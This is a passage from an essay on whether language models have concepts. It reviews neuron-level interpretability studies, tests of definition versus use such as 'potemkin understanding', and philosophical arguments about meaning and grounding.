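Researchers have mostly studied the directions discussed so far using words in isolation. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how a word's vector changes with context. They gave 23 language models about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or place in general knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the vector in the neutral prompt from the vector in each of the other prompts.

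Context moved words in different directions, so it did not simply add something like "think about situations" to every concept. The direction that best summarised the movements accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation. But words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and words for concrete things moved in directions closer to the average, so the movements were not random.

The movements were also similar across models. To predict how a word would move in one model, Hu and colleagues found the words that moved like it in another model, then averaged those words' movements in the first model. These predictions were clearly better than chance. The models were also more similar to one another than to word2vec, so simple word counts do not explain all of the similarity.

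Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because the relations between them stay the same, and flexible because context moves each one differently. The claim about stability goes beyond what they measured, which was mainly whether different models agree with each other. Suppose DOG is close to WOLF and far from GOLDFISH in a neutral prompt, but moves closer to GOLDFISH when the prompt is about typical situations, because both are pets. If every model showed the same change, the models would agree perfectly in both contexts even though the relations between the concepts had changed.

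A word's position along the direction for a property can change with the prompt, much as floating became more relevant to Barsalou's basketball. This is evidence against the strict stability claim, at least if we identify a concept with its vector in a sentence.

### Are single neurons properties?

Hinton could interpret some single units in his family-tree network, but most researchers came to think this would not work for language models. In these models, "neuron" usually means a unit in a multilayer perceptron (*MLP*) layer. Such a neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its own activity and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running vector that the layers read and modify (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

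But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A high-dimensional space has many such directions. Researchers therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that describe a model's activity as a small number of active features.

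Several studies from 2026 challenge this picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata went further in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons that seem mixed started with one idea and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

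Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how we count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and we could count this as one role or several. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites Murphy and Medin on this point, since things that look unrelated may belong together once we know what connects them. Tigges and colleagues therefore classify neurons by what they do in the network's computations. In another Qwen model, they found that most neurons have one role or a clearly dominant one, though some really are mixed.

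*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two share only the name John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

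The John neuron has one job, but it doesn't represent a property that the program and the evangelist share, unless having a certain name counts as one. Other neurons with one job seem to stand for individuals, such as the one Cammarata mentions for Donald Trump and the one for the Titanic. These are closer to the structuralist design, with a unit for each concept, than to the componential one. So discovering that neurons have single jobs would not show that concepts are bundles of properties, because that finding would also be compatible with atomism.

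Even if each neuron has only one job, a concept can still involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep active for each token so that their predictions get only slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, but it suggests that these models have one of the two features of a distributed representation, many units active at once, even if each unit has fewer jobs than researchers used to think.

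Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share space in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the same model could have both attribute directions in its residual stream and single-purpose neurons in its MLP layers.

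Showing that FEATHERS is part of BIRD on the containment reading would require finding a neuron or direction for feathers that is active whenever the model processes BIRD, and showing that switching it off changes what the model does with the concept. The closest evidence so far is about facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is consistent with the view that a model's knowledge about birds involves features such as feathers, but it doesn't show which of those features, if any, belong to the concept BIRD.

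## Does a language model that can use a definition have the concept?

A neuron or direction for feathers can be part of a model's concept BIRD only if the model has that concept. We usually judge whether people have a concept by what they can do with it, but theories of concepts disagree about which ability matters.

### Five tests

| Test | What someone with the concept BIRD can do | Who favours it |
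|---|---|---|
| Definition | Say what it takes to be a bird | Classical theorists |
| Sorting | Tell birds from other things, and typical birds from untypical ones | Prototype and exemplar theorists |
| Recombination | Think that any animal they can think about is a bird | Defenders of symbol processing |
| Conceptual role | Draw the right conclusions, such as that a bird probably hatched from an egg | Theory theorists and conceptual-role theorists |
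| Grounding | Have thoughts that are connected to actual birds | Atomists |

The test of recombination comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who proposed the *generality constraint* in 1982. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Rover is hungry and that Fido is asleep must also be able to think that Rover is asleep and that Fido is hungry. Otherwise they don't have the concepts HUNGRY and ASLEEP. The constraint is close to systematicity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact for theories of the mind to explain, whereas Evans made recombination a condition of having concepts.

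The classical view holds that people sort things by checking a definition, so anyone who passes the test of definition should also pass the test of sorting. But people often pass some of the tests and fail others. Readers of Gettier's cases can tell that Smith lacks knowledge, although they can't define knowledge. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Someone blind from birth can infer that a driver should stop at a red light, but can't pick out red things by sight. Few of us would say that these people lack the concepts, so failing one test is weak evidence that someone lacks a concept. A machine can sort coins without having a concept of money, so passing one test can also be weak evidence of having the concept.

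### From a description to a word

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reversed the test of definition by giving language models a description and having them produce the word. Each prompt contained one or more examples of a description followed by an arrow and its word, then a new description and an arrow. The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, named the right object 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24, and further examples hardly helped.

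The model did about equally well with other descriptions of the same objects, which GPT-3.5 had written for the study, and it did worse when the researchers shuffled the words. This suggests that it was not just recalling descriptions it had memorised during training. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model an example that paired the test description itself with a wrong answer, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. A system that only looked up descriptions in a table would not behave like this.

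Success at this task doesn't show that the model's concepts are definitions. One of the paper's descriptions of the moon is a round, glowing object in the night sky, which also fits a paper lantern. "Moon" is the right answer because someone who gives this description most likely means the moon, not because only the moon fits it.

Xu and colleagues then tested sorting. For each object, they took the model's activation vector at the arrow, just before it produced the word. They averaged the vectors of the other members of each category and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. This method, which treats a prototype as a central point in a space, correctly sorted 90.6% of 962 objects into 23 categories. An exemplar method, which compared each object with individual members, did about as well, so the result doesn't favour either theory. The researchers left out objects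 that belonged to more than one category, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that make human sorting interesting.

They also compared the vectors with people's judgements of similarity. In one task, people had seen pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. For the model, they paired the two objects with the most similar vectors and counted the third as its choice. The table compares LLaMA3-70B with FastText, which has one fixed vector per word, and with a set of vectors that has one per word sense.

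| Task | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| Odd one out (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Similarity ratings (correlation with people) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Guessing would get a third of the odd-one-out choices right. People disagree about these choices, so even a perfect method could predict only about 67.7% of them. The accuracy of the model's vectors was a little over halfway between guessing and that maximum. They were least accurate where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also learn about colour mostly by inference, and that their knowledge of it differs from that of sighted people. Some properties may be hard or impossible to learn from text alone.

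The vectors did better on properties that people can rate on a scale. Subtracting the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale gives a direction for size, and another animal's position along it predicts how large people think that animal is. Across 52 pairs of category and property, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. The vectors also predicted brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects, especially in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Vectors derived from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity in areas that process the early stages of vision.

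### Why models converge

To test whether the concepts depended on context, Xu and colleagues compared the similarities among all the objects under different sets of examples, much as Laakso and Cottrell had compared distances. The similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and the similarities after 24 examples correlated at 0.97. This supports a relational version of the stability claim, in which the similarities between concepts stay the same even if the vectors change. But the contexts differed only in which descriptions and words came first. Hu and colleagues' prompts, which directed attention to different aspects of a concept, are a harder test of stability.

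Among 67 open models, those that named more than 70% of the objects also arranged them in much the same way, while those that named fewer than half differed from the better models and from one another. Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better at naming objects (a correlation of 0.87) and on a range of language and reasoning tests (0.83).

A plausible explanation is that few arrangements work well for the task. If a model's vectors for OWL and HAMMER are close together, what it learns about hammers will affect its predictions about owls. Training corrects the resulting errors by moving the vectors apart. Larger models with more training data go through more of these corrections, and Xu and colleagues found that their arrangements were generally closer to LLaMA3-70B's. However, the models probably learned from much of the same text, so the shared arrangement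 could reflect how people write about objects as well as what the objects are like. The correlations also don't show that the arrangement causes good performance, because size and training data could improve both.

It is also unclear how much the models use these vectors. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but for someone finding their way it represents only the streets. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a system's internal state to represent something:

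- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to use this information.
- Using it enables the system to behave reliably in relation to the thing, even if conditions change a little.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman argues that some internal states of language models represent things, but leaves open whether any of them are concepts. The vectors at the arrow clearly carry information about objects, and the model's next word depends on them. But Xu and colleagues concede that models don't necessarily use such vectors when generating ordinary text. A model could therefore have a well-organised representation of birds in one task and fail to use it in another.

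### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

If someone can explain what a haiku is, we normally assume they could also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine when this assumption is justified. They describe a person's or model's interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to the definitions and examples that the person or model counts as correct, and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if every possible human interpretation f satisfies the following condition:

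*if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\**

A keystone works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human would, it can pass the keystone and still have the wrong interpretation. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

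Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing. They were wrong about 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain constraints, and equally often when editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't.

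A model might have a mistaken but consistent idea of a concept, or no consistent idea at all. To tell which, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a new conversation whether it was an example. On average, the judgement contradicted the original answer about 11% of the time. The figure was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

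The weak point of the argument is the comparison with people. No group of people took the same tests, and Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to classify posts from an online forum and experts supplied the right answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students contradicted themselves about bookends, though they had surely mastered the concept of furniture. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that a definition may not be enough even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without knowing how to apply it. When models had to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, their later answers were only modestly better.

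The results still count against treating a correct definition as the model's concept. If the model sorted things by the definition it gives, its sorting mistakes should follow from mistakes in the definition, but most did not. The definition may instead be something the model can produce on request, as Piantadosi and colleagues suggest it is for people.

### Do newer models still have this gap?

GPT-4o and the other models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Studies of newer models don't repeat its comparison of definitions with uses, but several test parts of it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something that fitted a concept and then judge whether it did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged single examples of their own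 and 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. In one case, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example with certain attributes and then denied that it had all of them.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong, like a person who always expects eight syllables in the middle line of a haiku instead of seven. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier answers.

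Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the potemkin test to 400 puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the rule to a new grid correctly in 63% to 89% of the puzzles. They then had to use the same rule in five other ways:

- write it as a computer program;
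- tell correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones;
- make a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from the second grid to the first.

They succeeded at all five in only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of this drop is because five tasks are harder to pass than one. But writing the program, the task closest to giving a definition, was among the hardest. The test was strict, because a program had to work for hundreds of grids, but it shows that defining a concept isn't always easier than using it. A model can repeat the definition of a haiku from its training text, but it has to work out the definition for a new puzzle.

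Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake in another task, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of potemkin understanding, but a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, so the figure would be low whatever the cause of the mistakes. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) provides better evidence of unreliable use. It tested each rule on ten new grids, and the model Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right for 93% of the rules but all ten for only 23%.

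Models may also know definitions less well than they seem to. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 altered definitions whose faults every model in the study missed. The two models that reason before answering both accepted another 78 faulty definitions that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these was missing the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified what had to fail before a backup took over. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, perhaps because the definition was so familiar.

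The newest models make few mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four versions that required the same ability. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, their average success rate fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right only about 85% of the time.

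The exam doesn't ask for definitions, but the mistakes models make on it are evidence about whether they have the concepts. If a model lacked the concept of one thing's being in front of another, it should fail all four versions of a question about it. But failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the best 12 models, most groups of four versions with any mistakes had them in just one version. The mistakes weren't all random slips, because different models tended to fail on the same version, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. People also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt at the original version of each question. For these models, an isolated failure is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing. In 8% of the wrong answers, however, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the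 one it was asked, which is closer to what we would expect from potemkin understanding.

### Which properties come to mind?

A model might sort things much as people do and still associate different properties with them. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with abstract concepts such as JUSTICE. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and had them list four properties, situations or associations for each, repeating the task ten times. They classified the answers into four kinds: things people can perceive or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and associations between words.

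The models listed many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and inner states. For each kind of answer, the researchers correlated the models' frequencies across the 293 words with the human frequencies. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's answers. A repetition with 235 words and different kinds of answer produced almost the same result, with 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

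Barsalou's caution about typicality ratings applies here, because the human figures compare one group's average with another's. One person's four answers might also be a poor match for the group average. Ten runs of one model may be more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. This could explain part of the difference between 0.38 and 0.97, but it doesn't explain why all the models tend towards verbal associations.

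Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as colour and taste. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. In two versions of Gemma 3, they found internal features that tracked some of the dimensions, and strengthening these features made the model list more properties of the corresponding kind. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but don't produce it unless asked.

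How much this matters depends on what we mean by a concept. For Machery, a concept is the information that comes to mind by default, so these results suggest that the models' concept of justice differs from ours. If a concept also includes properties that a thinker is ready to infer, the difference is much smaller. The human lists are also limited, as Rosch and Mervis's were, because people may list what is easy to put into words.

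### Can words have meaning without things?

None of these results shows that a model's words are about anything. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on the messages between two people on land. It learns to predict what they will say and eventually can imitate them. But it has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from text alone.

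Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this objection assumes meaning depends on reference. They argue that we understand many expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". Even for "postage stamp", no physical property seems necessary, since a country could have stamps made of glass or stamps that exist only online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, here its relations to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards became a form of payment, we knew at once that people could buy stamps with them.

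The account of stamps looks rather like a classical definition in terms of function. But a classical definition would build POSTAGE STAMP from simpler parts such as PAYMENT and DELIVERY, whereas here each concept gets its meaning partly from the others, as force, mass and acceleration do in the equation f = ma.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn conceptual roles from text. People's concepts affect what they write, just as gravity affects how the moon moves. We can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, so a model may be able to work out some of the relations between concepts from text. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states are related, and we can't tell that from its training data or design. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence that models do learn such relations.

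The examples show that not every meaningful expression needs a referent, but they don't show that a thinker could do without reference altogether. Aphid-sized accordions don't exist, but aphids and accordions do. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference can't determine the concept of a stamp because nobody has considered every possible stamp. But Putnam's account of reference doesn't require anyone to have done so. People could refer to gold long before they knew what would count as gold in every case.

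Twin Earth is a harder case for conceptual roles, because "water" once had the same role on both planets but, on Putnam's view, referred to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, and treat it as one optional part of a conceptual role. They add that WATER already had meaning before chemists discovered H2O, and that the discovery gave it a richer role. This is a good reason to think that understanding comes in degrees and that the octopus understands something about coconuts, but it doesn't explain what makes the octopus's word refer to coconuts.

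### Two worlds with the same text

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that text can't settle what a model's words mean. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language pairs each concept with exactly one word.
2. Two communities in very different worlds could have no concepts in common, and yet have equally many concepts, the same words, and the same probability of each word in each context.
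3. A language model learns only these probabilities.
4. So nothing the model learns determines whether its words express one community's concepts or the other's.
5. So the model doesn't understand its words.

The first premise is a simplification, since words have synonyms and several senses, but this doesn't seem to matter to the argument. The second premise is plausible for a small amount of text. Suppose we keep every sentence about Hinton's English family but reinterpret them with the sexes reversed, so that "father" means mother and "Colin has-father James" is about a girl and her mother. The sentences are all true of this possible family too, so a network trained on them alone could not distinguish it from the original.

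But the more text there is, the harder this becomes. If we add that mothers give birth, the reversed reading needs a new meaning for "give birth", and each fact about beards, armies or first names requires another change. Nissani supports the second premise with the principle that whatever exists is possible. Since our concepts exist, the principle shows that a set like ours is possible, but not that a completely different set could produce the same text. Some concepts would probably have to be the same. If "seven" behaves identically in every calculation in both worlds, it is hard to see what could make it express a different concept. A conceptual-role theorist would say the same of every word, and so would deny that the two communities' concepts were different.

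The third premise confuses what a model is trained to do with what it learns in order to do it. Hinton's network received only names and relationships, but it developed units for nationality and generation. Xu and colleagues found that a model produces the same word for different descriptions of the same object, and that the similarities among objects stay nearly constant across contexts. These findings are hard to reconcile with Nissani's claim that language models have no set of abstract representations of concepts.

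The last step of the argument fails even if the others succeed. Before modern chemistry, people understood the word "water" even though only the liquid around them determined what it referred to. A model's words might get their reference from the people who wrote its training text, just as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms because other people could identify them. But Putnam had seen trees and meant to use the word as others did, and it is not obvious that a language model does anything comparable.

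The octopus and two-worlds arguments are about systems that learn from text alone, but many current models also process pictures. Kelly and colleagues included an image with 58% of their questions. A photograph of a mug looks the way it does because of the mug, so a model that can count the mugs in it has a connection to mugs that the octopus never had to coconuts. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodality did not close the gap in the properties that models list for abstract concepts. For these concepts, the models most often leave out how things feel.
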